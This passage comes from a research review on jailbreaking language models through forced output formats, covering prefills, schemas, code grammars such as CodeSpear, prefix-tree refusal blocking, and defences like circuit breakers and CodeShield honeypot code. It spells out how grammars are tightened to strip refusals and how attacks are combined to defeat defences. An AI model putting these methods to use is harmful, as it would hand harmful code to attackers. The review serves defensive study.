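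The direct requests provide a partial check on the judge. It classified only 1.2% of GPT-4o's replies to direct AdvBench requests as harmful, so it doesn't misclassify ordinary refusals as harmful help. As with prefilled replies, it could still overrate long, cooperative text with nothing useful in it. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that widely used GPT-4-based judges overestimated success by an average of 27% compared with human judgement. It tested other attacks on older models, so the figure can't be used to correct this study's results. But even subtracting 27 points from 95.8% would leave about 69%, more than three times the rate for direct requests.

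GPT-4o also served as the screener in one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested. If it failed to recognise some text as harmful, it could let that text through as the screener and then, as the judge, mark the reply safe. This would make the defence look more effective than it was.

The conference's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, gave the study a badge for reproduced results. The badge makes an error in running the experiments less likely, but repeating them with the same judge would also repeat the judge's mistakes.

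### Disclosure and response

Cisco told OpenAI about its jailbreak in 2024 and suggested countermeasures, but had received no response when it published. Zhang and colleagues disclosed their attack to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, and their project page mentions no reply from either. The version of GPT-4o they tested dates from November 2024, three months after OpenAI launched the feature and Cisco found the first bypass. Any changes OpenAI had made by the time of the tests did not stop the new attack.

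Zhang and colleagues also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged the issue. Such a decoding library applies whatever schema it receives, so the service that uses it would normally be responsible for screening for harmful text. The researchers cannot see what OpenAI and Google have changed internally, and they warn against assuming that any particular service is now protected.

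## Can an ordinary code grammar stop a model from refusing?

A standard Python grammar with no harmful text in it can make many models comply with malicious coding requests that they would otherwise refuse. Zhang, Lu and Li call this attack *CodeSpear*. On five models served through APIs, it roughly tripled both the share of requests that led to harmful output and the share that led to code implementing the request. Screening the grammar, which stopped most of the simpler schema attacks, would not stop CodeSpear, because programmers use the same grammar for legitimate work.

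### An open request and a clean grammar

The attacker writes the harmful request in an ordinary message and attaches the grammar. The grammar rules out the usual apology, as in the earlier calculation with three possible outputs. The attack takes one query, and the attacker doesn't need to reword the request or know anything about the model.

CodeSpear leaves the harmful request in the message, whereas the schema attack hid it in the schema, so a filter that reads messages has a better chance of catching CodeSpear. Zhang, Lu and Li do not rely on such filters, because anyone who runs a model locally can leave them out and an API provider may not accept the delay they add. Harmful output still tripled in the API tests, despite any filters the providers had in place.

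### Two measures of harm

The researchers tested ten models. They ran four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3 8B locally. They used OpenAI's API for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and the hosting service Fireworks AI for gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. The test set had 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. Both collections also contain versions with added jailbreak text, which the researchers left out so that any change would come from the grammar. They ran each test three times and averaged the results, so repeated attempts did not inflate the rates.

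A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every reply first on whether it was harmful and then on whether the code fulfilled the request.

| Models | Harmful output | Code that implements the request |
|---|---|---|
| Five API models | 22.0% → 67.4% | 11.0% → 36.6% |
| Five local models | 54.9% → 81.8% | 36.6% → 54.6% |

The second measure is a better guide to real harm. A program with alarming function names but no useful code inside the functions may look harmful to a judge, but an attacker can't use it. Someone with no programming skill could run a complete program, so it is more dangerous than written advice that the reader must first turn into code. The first measure still has some value, since a skilled attacker might finish a partial program.

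The grammar had a similar effect on both groups of models. Among requests that had not previously led to harmful output, a net 58% now did on the API models and 60% on the local ones. For code that implements the request, the figures were 29% and 28%. The rise looks larger on the API models because they refused more to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, gave harmful output on about 70% of direct requests, so there were few refusals for the grammar to remove.

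The results for the API models also differ between the two test sets.

| Model | RMCBench, harmful | RMCBench, implements request | MalwareBench, harmful | MalwareBench, implements request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% → 55.5% | 26.0% → 44.0% | 31.9% → 50.1% | 4.1% → 19.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.8% → 53.5% | 26.9% → 39.6% | 22.7% → 52.1% | 1.9% → 20.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.8% → 66.3% | 13.7% → 31.9% | 10.9% → 64.7% | 1.3% → 21.9% |
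| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.4% → 84.6% | 13.4% → 56.2% | 23.8% → 80.3% | 3.0% → 33.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% → 85.5% | 17.4% → 64.3% | 20.3% → 81.4% | 2.7% → 35.0% |

Harmful output rose by about the same amount on both sets. But the rate of code that implements the request rose about tenfold on MalwareBench, from an average of 2.6% to 26.1%, and less than threefold on RMCBench, from 19.5% to 47.2%. Without the grammar, most of the output the judge flagged on MalwareBench did not implement the request.

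The judge decided whether code "implements the request" by reading it, without running it. Zhang, Lu and Li checked 100 random replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 87% for harm and 85% for implementation. Suppose the judge was wrong on the other 13% and 15%, at the same rates with and without the grammar, and every error made the attack look more effective. Harmful output on the API models would still have risen, from 35% to 54%, but the rise in code that implements the request would disappear. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but every reply under the grammar is a program, and a judge could easily mistake a tidy program for a working one.

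### Does the grammar make the code worse?

Zhang, Lu and Li argue that CodeSpear has an advantage over general-purpose jailbreaks because grammars help models write code, while elaborate prompts hinder them. Their comparison partly supports this. On the API models, a well-known role-play jailbreak called DAN lowered harmful output from 22.0% to 13.8%, though this may be because the models had learned to recognise DAN, not because it made their code worse. The strongest alternative, CodeJailbreaker, was designed for coding requests, which it disguises as notes describing a change to a program. It reached 40.0% for harmful output and 20.4% for code that implements the request, and on gpt-oss-120b it slightly outperformed CodeSpear on RMCBench.

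Valid syntax does not guarantee that a program works. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that models produced working code significantly more often when they generated freely than when decoding enforced a language's type rules, which govern what kinds of data each operation accepts. The paper's explanation is that a constraint helps only when the programs it permits match both what the user wants and what the model tends to write. A Python grammar is looser than a set of type rules, so it should do less damage, but it can still push a model into code it would not otherwise have written.

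Under the grammar, Llama 3 8B apparently produced more programs that looked malicious but fewer that worked. On MalwareBench, its harmful output rose from 48.7% to 70.1%, while code that implemented the request fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. This was the only one of the 20 pairings of a model with a test set in which the second measure fell.

The choice of programming language seems to matter little. The researchers repeated the attack on two Qwen models with C++ and Java grammars. The rate of harmful output from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from well below 40% without a grammar to more than 70% with the original grammar and with both new ones.

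### GPT-5 and the empty program

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini resisted better than the other API models, partly because both often answered with "pass", Python's do-nothing statement. Programmers use it as a placeholder where the syntax requires a statement.

The researchers then removed "pass" from the grammar and repeated the attack.

| Model and measure | No grammar | Python grammar | Python grammar without "pass" |
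|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, RMCBench, harmful | 32.1% | 55.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5, RMCBench, implements request | 26.0% | 44.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, RMCBench, harmful | 27.8% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, RMCBench, implements request | 26.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5, MalwareBench, implements request | 4.1% | 19.1% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, MalwareBench, implements request | 1.9% | 20.6% | 24.4% |

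An attacker can block any safe answer that always takes the same form. The attacker only has to spot the pattern in the model's reply and delete the one grammar rule that allows it. A refusal written as a code comment would be just as easy to block, because programs run without comments. The altered grammar would still pass a screen for harmful text, since it contains none.

However, GPT-5 still gave some harmless replies when it could not use "pass". Under the full grammar, 44.5% of its RMCBench replies were not harmful, and removing "pass" made a net third of those harmful. The other two-thirds stayed harmless, whether by design or because GPT-5 failed at the task. Python has many other ways to do nothing, such as a function that returns immediately. An attacker could forbid these too, but would eventually have to ban structures that a malicious program needs. The proposed defence, CodeShield,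 therefore trains models to give many different harmless programs.

### Blocking refusals one at a time

An earlier attack, AttackPrefixTree, listed refusals to keep them out of the model's output, and built a new constraint for each harmful request (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking*).

1. The attacker sends the request, at first with no constraint.
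2. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, checks the first stretch of the reply.
3. If the reply is a refusal, the attacker adds its opening to a list of forbidden openings and tries again.
4. If the text is harmful, the attacker keeps it and asks the model to continue from there.
5. When several branches have reached the length limit, the attacker keeps the one that the guard model rates most harmful.

The attack's average success rate on five older open-weight models was between 72% and 98%, depending on the test set. JailMine, an earlier method that also suppresses refusals, scored only two or three percentage points lower. Against two small DeepSeek-R1 models, the attack succeeded on every request when aimed at the reasoning, but on only 35% to 44% of requests when aimed at the answer that followed. The prefill experiments found a similar gap.

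Searching more branches uses many more tokens, and with over 30 forbidden openings the software takes so long to prepare the constraint that the service may time out. CodeSpear avoids this work because a code grammar lists what the model may write, which rules out every prose refusal, including wordings the attacker has never seen. Removing "pass" from the grammar combines the two approaches, because the attacker still lists what is permitted but also forbids one specific answer.

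Researchers disagree about whether AttackPrefixTree works. In their paper on schema attacks, Zhang and colleagues write that it fails because the decoding libraries XGrammar and Outlines don't support patterns that specify how a text must not begin. Li and colleagues, however, report that they ran their experiments with Outlines. The missing support can be worked around, since any finite list of forbidden openings can be rewritten as a longer pattern of permitted ones.

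Zhang, Lu and Li got poor results when they tried the method on their coding requests. On the API models, it raised harmful output only from 22.0% to 27.7%. On the local models, it averaged about 30%, well below the 54.9% for simply asking. One possible reason is that the guard model selects text that sounds dangerous, which is a bad way to find a working program.

### JSON and tool arguments

An ordinary JSON schema should weaken refusal less than a code grammar does, if models use its free-text fields to refuse. A field with a fixed list of values may leave no room to refuse, but the model can only pick from values the caller already wrote. The model's choice could still do harm if it triggers an action, such as approving a payment. OpenAI's custom tools can require that their input follow a code grammar, and a tool set up this way would be open to the same attack as any other code output.

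The clearest evidence that models can decline in a free-text field comes from a study of honesty, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), in which models filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the customer's mood, a required field with fixed choices, in 20 of 20 trials. In the free-text field for a quotation, it invented nothing in 20 trials and wrote that no quote was available. On a similar task about social media posts, giving every field a way to report missing evidence cut GPT-5.5's inventions from 40 out of 40 to none.

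GPT-5.5 could have ignored these schemas because they were only instructions in the prompt, not enforced by constrained decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 did ignore them on the social media task, explaining in prose in all 40 trials why it could not fill in the form.

Usman also enforced schemas on five smaller open-weight models. The schema allowed the answer "insufficient evidence", but in 203 trials the models never gave that answer on the three fields that mattered most. The same models had also invented answers in 82% to 100% of trials when they could write freely, so the schema had few honest answers to suppress, and the result is not strong evidence against relying on this option.

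The closest comparison for harmful requests uses multiple-choice questions. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions in which all four answers were harmful and asked models to choose one and explain why. They then added refusal as a fifth option.

| Model | Harmful answers, no refusal option | Harmful answers, with refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
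| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The refusal option made a large difference to the first three models and almost none to Llama. Llama chose it only 2.0% of the time, but refused in its own words on another 33.3% of questions. It could do this because the format was only a request. If software had enforced the five options, Llama would have had to pick one of them. Chen and colleagues did not test enforcement, but their results suggest that it would weaken refusals most in models that refuse only in their usual prose.

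Results for tool calls are mixed. The closest JSON counterpart to CodeSpear is the function-calling baseline in Cisco's test, which barely raised the rate of harmful replies. But in Pan and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and only 3% as an agent with tools, even though no grammar prevented it from refusing. The agent's prompt also contained a role description and instructions for using tools, so the tool definitions may not account for the whole drop. A free-text field would offer little protection for a model like this, because it rarely refused even when no software restricted its output.

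## Can training make a model safe under any forced format?

Training can make a model much safer under the kinds of format it was trained on, but no published method covers every format a caller could impose. One method cut harmful output under a Python grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%. Another cut the success rate of a schema attack from 84% to 32%, but the rate was 78% when the attacker also disguised the prompt. Both results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

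### What the model would have to learn

Suppose a caller sends a harmful request, fixes some of the text and restricts the rest to a set of permitted outputs. Let P_harm be the total probability that the model gives to the harmful outputs in that set, and P_safe the total for the safe ones. Apart from the distortions of token-by-token masking, the chance of a harmful result is

P_harm / (P_harm + P_safe)

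A model that is safe under any format keeps this fraction small whatever output the caller has fixed or forbidden. Ordinary refusal training raises P_safe almost entirely by teaching the model to refuse in prose, mostly at the start of a reply. Much of that gain disappears if the caller has already written the start or forbidden prose.

Training cannot make a model safe under every possible format. A caller could permit only two outputs, a fluent harmful answer and a page of random letters, and to be safe the model would have to assign the random letters a higher probability. But that caller would already have the harmful answer, so the failure would matter little. A more realistic aim is to train the model to have safe answers in every format that programmers commonly require, and to make those answers hard to exclude without also excluding the harmful ones.

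### Practising recovery from a harmful opening

Recovery training addresses prefills. Ordinary training data contains few replies that start to comply and then refuse, so Qi and colleagues added some. In the Paris example, the model would see the forbidden question and the opening "The weather in Paris today is", and would learn to continue with a refusal. For a request x, an opening s and a refusal r, training minimises

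−log p(r | x, s)

whereas ordinary refusal training minimises −log p(r | x), which gives the model no direct practice at continuing from s.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, used this loss as one of four terms in a defence meant mainly to stop users from editing refusal out of a model's weights. At every training step, they randomly chose one of 86 affirmative openings for each harmful request. The openings ranged from formal phrases to headings, numbered lists and code blocks. Two of the other terms preserve the model's usual refusals and its usual answers to harmless requests.

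Tests of the defence covered eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and used openings and requests that were not in the training data. A classifier scored the harm in each reply, and training lowered the average score under prefill from 0.339 to 0.036. These are average harm scores, so they can't be compared directly with the attack success rates in other studies. The table shows three of the models before and after training.

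| Model | Harm score under prefill | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.448 → 0.015 | 6.0% → 8.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.289 → 0.003 | 4.3% → 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 → 0.022 | 5.1% → 6.4% |

The harmless requests come from test sets designed to detect excessive caution, so a model would refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use. Microsoft's Phi-4 was affected most, refusing 21.7% of the test requests after training. Before training, none of the eight models refused more than 10.3%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall for any of the three models in the table.

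The recovery examples explain only part of the improvement. When Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without them, the harm score still fell from 0.101 to 0.062, about half of the full drop. Such examples also do not guarantee a good result. ART, a rival defence that also trains on harmful openings, left the same model with a score of 0.302, about three times its score with no defence.

The test openings were new to the models but fairly similar to the training ones. Each was either an agreement followed by a line break or a heading made from the request. In FAR.AI's much larger study, generic agreements were among the weaker prefills, and the strongest imitated internal system messages or the model's own safety check. INSEP's results don't show whether a model trained on 86 agreements would resist those stronger prefills.

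Other work also suggests that protection against prefills depends heavily on the model and on the length of the opening. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training aimed at attacks in the prompt and tests whether it also helps against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Average attack success over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models ended at 5.5% or below, so the other two must still have averaged at least 46%. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a training method called Deep Alignment worked against short harmful openings, but after 500 tokens the model refused only about 40% of the time. Their own activation classifier kept refusals near 100% at that length, with almost no refusals of harmless requests. However, the serving software has to run the classifier, so someone with their own copy of the model can leave it out.

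The classifier works because the model still represents a request as harmful during a prefill attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that this representation is as strong as when the model refuses. Adding the internal state that normally accompanies a refusal raised the refusal rate to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This suggests that a defence could act on the internal state directly, without training the model on every possible opening.

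### Redirecting harmful internal states

*Circuit breakers* are a training method based on that idea. They change how the model's internal activations develop when it starts to produce harmful content, so that the model stops or becomes incoherent. In principle, this should work wherever the harmful text begins and whoever wrote it.

A format control can prevent the model from stopping, because constrained decoding masks the end token until the output is complete. Suppose a schema requires a city and then a description, and the model's internal state shifts away from complying just after the city. The model can't end the reply there and has to write a description, but the field accepts any text, so the description may be very short or garbled. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect circuit breakers to produce a degraded answer under a schema. If the schema also sets a minimum length or requires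 several more fields, the model has to keep writing and has more chances to return to the harmful answer.

An experiment with 50 AdvBench requests compared attacks on Llama 3 8B with attacks on a public version of the same model that had circuit breakers. One of the attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo, disguises the request in the prompt and leaves the output unconstrained.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
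|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompt | 82% | 6% |
| Harmful request in the schema | 84% | 32% |
| Request split between prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
| Disguised prompt with the harmful schema | 94% | 78% |

With 50 requests, the 32% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the defence clearly helps against the schema alone. But the combination still succeeded on 39 of the 50 requests, so the defence clearly fails against it.

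Zhang and colleagues say this happens because the disguise keeps the harmful internal state from forming and the schema then commits the model to the answer, but they did not measure the internal states in this test. Their account also does not easily explain why the disguised prompt succeeded only 6% of the time on its own. If the disguise had kept the harmful state from forming, the circuit breakers should have had little to act on in that case either. Perhaps the disguise only delays or weakens that state, and the defence still works as long as the model is free to stop.

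*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a different kind of training, which teaches a model to draft an answer and check it before replying. With a prefill alone, 98.7% of replies were safe. When the researchers combined a prefill with prompts that another language model had rewritten to disguise the request, 78.3% were safe. A defence that passes separate tests for disguised prompts and forced formats may therefore still fail when an attacker combines them.

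Circuit breakers did not noticeably reduce the model's ability to produce valid JSON for ordinary schemas. At three levels of difficulty, the rate of valid JSON was the same or two percentage points lower. At the hardest level, it was six points higher, a difference of only three schemas. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the contents of the JSON were still correct.

Results on other models are less consistent. Brugere and colleagues applied circuit breakers to their eight models with the published default settings, and the average harm score under prefill fell from 0.339 to 0.161. On Qwen2.5-7B it barely changed, from 0.101 to 0.098. After a search over 100 settings, one version of that model reached 0.013, so the method may be sound but its defaults suited to only some models. A developer cannot assume that published settings will work on a new model without testing them.

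### Refusing in code

Recovery training and circuit breakers both leave open what a model should write when every permitted output is a program. Zhang, Lu and Li's proposed defence, *CodeShield*, teaches it to write harmless code that has nothing to do with the request. They call this *honeypot code*. For each harmful request, the model learns this order of preference:

refusal in prose > unrelated harmless code > harmful code

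The model should refuse in prose as usual unless a grammar rules prose out, in which case harmless code is the best remaining choice.

The method uses direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. For a request x, a preferred output a and a rejected output b, the loss is

−log σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b)), where s(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

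Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a fixed copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when training increases the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's probability.

Zhang, Lu and Li created 2,000 harmful coding requests and obtained the harmful code by using a grammar to constrain the target model's output. For each request, they drew five random programs from a public collection of ordinary code. Each program appears in two pairs, ranked below the refusal in one and above the harmful code in the other, giving 20,000 pairs in all. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their skills.

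The earlier calculation with three outputs shows why this should work. Suppose training leaves the probability of a refusal at 0.95 but lowers that of the requested program from 0.03 to 0.001, with the remaining 0.049 going to harmless programs. A user without a grammar would see almost no difference, but compliance under the code-only grammar would fall from 60% to 2%.

To test whether the honeypot code was responsible, Zhang, Lu and Li also trained each model with ordinary refusal pairs, in which a prose refusal is preferred to harmful code. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful output, averaged over two test sets. The first figure in each cell is without a grammar, and the second is with the standard Python grammar.

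| Model | Original | Refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4% → 83.1% | 5.4% → 77.4% | 2.1% → 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% → 84.3% | 34.3% → 45.5% | 22.6% → 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5% → 66.7% | 9.5% → 46.6% | 4.8% → 7.9% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, refusal training nearly eliminated harmful output in ordinary use but did almost nothing under the grammar. On the other two models, it helped noticeably under the grammar too. This can happen because training on a refusal pair can reduce the loss by making the harmful code less likely, as well as by making the refusal more likely. Other programs the model had considered then become relatively more likely. It is unclear why this happened less in the coding model. CodeShield worked much better on all three models, reducing the share of replies with code that implemented the request to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

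Oddly, CodeShield training left Qwen2.5-7B safer with the grammar than without it. The training pairs contain harmful programs but no harmful prose, so the model may still have given harmful explanations when it was free to write them.

The effect on coding ability varied. These are the shares of ordinary programming problems each model solved on its first attempt, averaged over two standard tests.

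| Model | Original | Refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

Zhang, Lu and Li call the loss acceptable. For Llama it was almost seven points, about an eighth of the problems it had been able to solve. Every model scored slightly lower after refusal training than after training on the honeypot code, so that code is probably not the cause of the loss. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B likely comes from the 40,000 extra coding tasks, which may also have offset some of the loss in the other models.

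### When attackers know about the defence

An attacker can forbid a fixed safe answer, as the experiments with GPT-5's empty programs showed, but CodeShield's random programs have no common pattern to forbid. Zhang, Lu and Li tested this by having another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read each reply and tighten the grammar to exclude the harmless code, for up to ten rounds. The highest rate of harmful output on any model and test set was 12.6%, up from 7.9% before the grammar changed.

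That is a good result, but the test counts only the reply from the final round. A real attacker would keep the most useful reply from any round, so the figure could understate the risk. The attacker in this test also changed only the grammar. A harder test for CodeShield would combine a disguised prompt with forced text in the output, which defeated circuit breakers. A grammar can force the first lines of a program as easily as a schema can force the first field of a form. CodeShield's training pairs contain whole programs, and none show how to turn a harmful beginning into something harmless. Recovery examples written in code might fill that gap.

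### What honest users would receive

An honest user who gets a prose refusal knows that the model has declined, but one who gets honeypot code may mistake it for an answer. If a security engineer asks for a legitimate network scanner under a Python grammar and the model mistakes the request for an attack, the engineer gets a valid program that does something else. A person would probably notice, but an automated system might run the program, save it or pass it to another model. Code that is harmless in a public collection can do damage if other software relies on its output.

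Zhang, Lu and Li's coding tests do not measure how often this would happen, because they use general programming problems that models are unlikely to mistake for attacks. INSEP's tests suggest that such mistakes are not rare in safety-trained models, at least on requests chosen to provoke them. A useful test would give a CodeShield model legitimate security tasks, with its output constrained by a grammar, and count how often it returned unrelated code.

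A comment explaining the refusal would help the honest user, but a grammar can forbid comments. The safe answer that is hardest for an attacker to remove is also the hardest for an honest user to recognise. As a way around this, Zhang and colleagues, in their work on schemas, suggest a refusal token that no caller's grammar can mask. A model trained to use it could decline openly under any schema or grammar, and would need the honeypot code only where someone else controls the decoding software.

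### Refusing through a tool call

No published study appears to train a model to refuse inside the arguments of a forced tool call. The nearest experiments let the model decide whether to call a tool. Nawal and colleagues trained seven open-weight models on examples without tools, pairing 80 harmful requests with prose refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The rate of harmful calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

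Refusal training in prose can therefore carry over to tools, but it did so without side effects in only three of the seven models. Granite 3.1 and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens, and Llama 3.2 3B lost about a fifth of its harmless calls. Each model was trained only once, so some of these failures may be due to the particular settings used. Even in the three successful models, the training may not help when a call is forced, because they learned to withhold the call.

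Refusals also seem easier to break when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues used GCG, a gradient-based attack, on requests that a model refused both in conversation and with tools. The attack succeeded more often and in fewer steps when the model had tools.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan, consider safety if needed, and then either act or call a refusal tool that ends the task and records a reason. During training, a judge model compared pairs of complete runs and chose the safer one, which rewarded agents for refusing early. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, the average harm score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4's rose from 0.06 to 0.09, but its refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%.

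If the caller requires a tool call but doesn't specify which tool, a model could decline by calling a refusal tool. This would not help if the caller named a different tool or left the refusal tool off the list. The model would then need a safe argument, such as a note in a text field saying that it has declined. Some tools have no safe argument. For example, if a payment tool accepts only a recipient and an amount from fixed lists, any valid call moves money.

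### Whether the results hold for larger models

Most of these defences have been tested only on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would make them easier to train, but the weakness does not reliably shrink with size. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, switching from conversation to tool use reduced refusals more in the bigger model for two model families and less for one.

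| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 43.4 points (8B) | 67.3 points (32B) |
| Gemma 4 | 15.5 points (12B) | 27.3 points (31B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 84.4 points (8B) | 28.4 points (70B) |

Small models can also make a defence look better than it is, because they are too weak to follow the instructions in some attacks. The attack that splits a request between the prompt and the schema requires the model to combine the parts. It succeeded on only 24% of requests against the undefended Llama 3 8B, but on more than 94% against GPT-5 and other leading models. The 14% success rate with circuit breakers is therefore very weak evidence of how circuit breakers would perform on a model that can follow the instructions.

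Commercial models offer some indirect evidence that training can work at a larger scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every prefill, and GPT-5 often wrote empty programs under a grammar. The developers have not published the training behind either behaviour, so it is unknown whether it resembles recovery training or CodeShield, or how much it increased refusals of harmless requests.

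## What do hosted providers allow today?

As of December 2026, Anthropic's newest large models reject prefills (replies that the caller begins and the model continues) and forced tool calls, but accept output schemas. OpenAI's models do not continue prefills, but they accept schemas and some grammars. Google's and DeepSeek's services continued prefills in tests during 2026. The controls available to a caller often depend on the specific model and host, not just on the developer.

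| Service | Prefill | Forced tool call | Output schema | Caller's own grammar | Refusal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejected from Claude 4.6 on; accepted by Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (December 2026) | Rejected by Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; accepted by Haiku 5.5 (December 2026) | Accepted (December 2026) | JSON Schema and simple text patterns only (December 2026) | A stop reason, with a category on newer models (December 2026) |
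| OpenAI | Not continued (2026) | Accepted (2024) | Accepted (2024) | Accepted for custom tools (2026) | A separate field (2024) |
| Google, for Gemini | Accepted (2026) | Accepted (2024) | Accepted (2025) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | Accepted (May 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon Bedrock | Rejected for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | Accepted (undated documentation) | For Claude, only versions 4.5 and 4.6 (2026) | Unconfirmed | A stop reason, for Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
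| Fireworks AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Accepted (2026) | Unconfirmed |

Each date shows when the provider documented a control or when researchers used it. The entries from 2024 and 2025 may be out of date, because providers can change the rules with each new model. "Unconfirmed" does not mean the provider blocks the control. The current rules at Mistral and at OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' services, are also unconfirmed.

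The entry for prefill at OpenAI combines two slightly different accounts. One, by Do, lists OpenAI's API as blocking prefills, but cites a forum post by an OpenAI engineer rather than a test. The other, by Brůna and colleagues, describes an API that accepts the caller's text but makes the model start a new reply. In both accounts, the caller can't make the model finish a sentence the caller started.

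### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic used to recommend prefill. *Prefill Claude's response*, one of its early guides, referred readers to a blog post about Claude 2.1 for an example of how well prefill worked. In 2025, the company still wrote that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance.

An example in Anthropic's 2025 documentation shows a harmless version of the attack, in which a prefill prevents a stock opening instead of a refusal. Claude has played Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns when the user asks what it can deduce from a muddy shoe. Without a prefill, Claude drops the role and begins "As an AI assistant". It answers as Holmes when the reply is prefilled with the character's name in brackets.

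The same documentation restricted prefill to requests without extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons in writing before it answers. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a public beta of output schemas for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The schemas offered a replacement for the most common use of prefill, controlling the output format.

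Anthropic's API rejects prefills for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.6 with 1 million-token context support*, 2026), and for its successors. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* reproduces the error message, which includes "the conversation must end with a user message". The old prefill guide's URL now leads to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*.

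The Sonnet 5.5 guide recommends a different replacement for each use of prefill:

| Purpose of the prefill | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|
| Fix the output format | Use an output schema, or a tool with fields limited to listed values |
| Skip a preamble | Ask for a direct answer in the system prompt |
| Avoid unwanted refusals | Give clear instructions in the user message |
| Continue an interrupted reply | Quote the end of the reply in the user message and ask the model to go on |
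| Remind the model of the context | Put the reminder in the user message |

The advice on unwanted refusals suggests that Anthropic knew some customers used prefill to get past them. Their requests may mostly have been harmless ones that the model was too cautious to answer.

Neither this guide nor Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* gives a reason for the withdrawal. A technical conflict with reasoning may partly explain it, since prefill never worked with extended thinking and newer Claude models think by default. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 rejects prefills even though it doesn't think unless asked, and Haiku 5.5 rejects them even with thinking turned off. Security is another plausible reason, but that is a guess.

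OpenAI has given a security reason for not offering prefill. When a developer asked for the feature, an OpenAI engineer wished the company could release it, because it is useful for writing prompts, but explained that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training" (quoted in Do).

An outside developer had earlier made a similar argument to Anthropic's users on an online forum, calling the withdrawal of prefill an easy way to remove a tool used in automated jailbreaking. The developer had filled a conversation with 100 invented exchanges, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions about hazardous biology. Claude declined to answer 1.5% of the questions when the API labelled the invented replies as Claude's own, and all of them when the developer pasted the exchanges in as plain text with typed speaker labels.

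This experiment supports a broader restriction than Anthropic's rule that the last message must come from the user. The invented replies came earlier in the conversation, and the model wrote its entire final answer itself, so that rule would not stop a caller from doing the same.

Anthropic checks one part of the conversation history on some newer models. The API returns Claude's reasoning in digitally signed blocks, which the caller sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API returns an error if the caller has changed an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that followed it. This should make it hard for attackers to plant false reasoning in those blocks, which they can do on services that accept reasoning from the caller. But the caller can remove the blocks and send the edited conversation without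 them.

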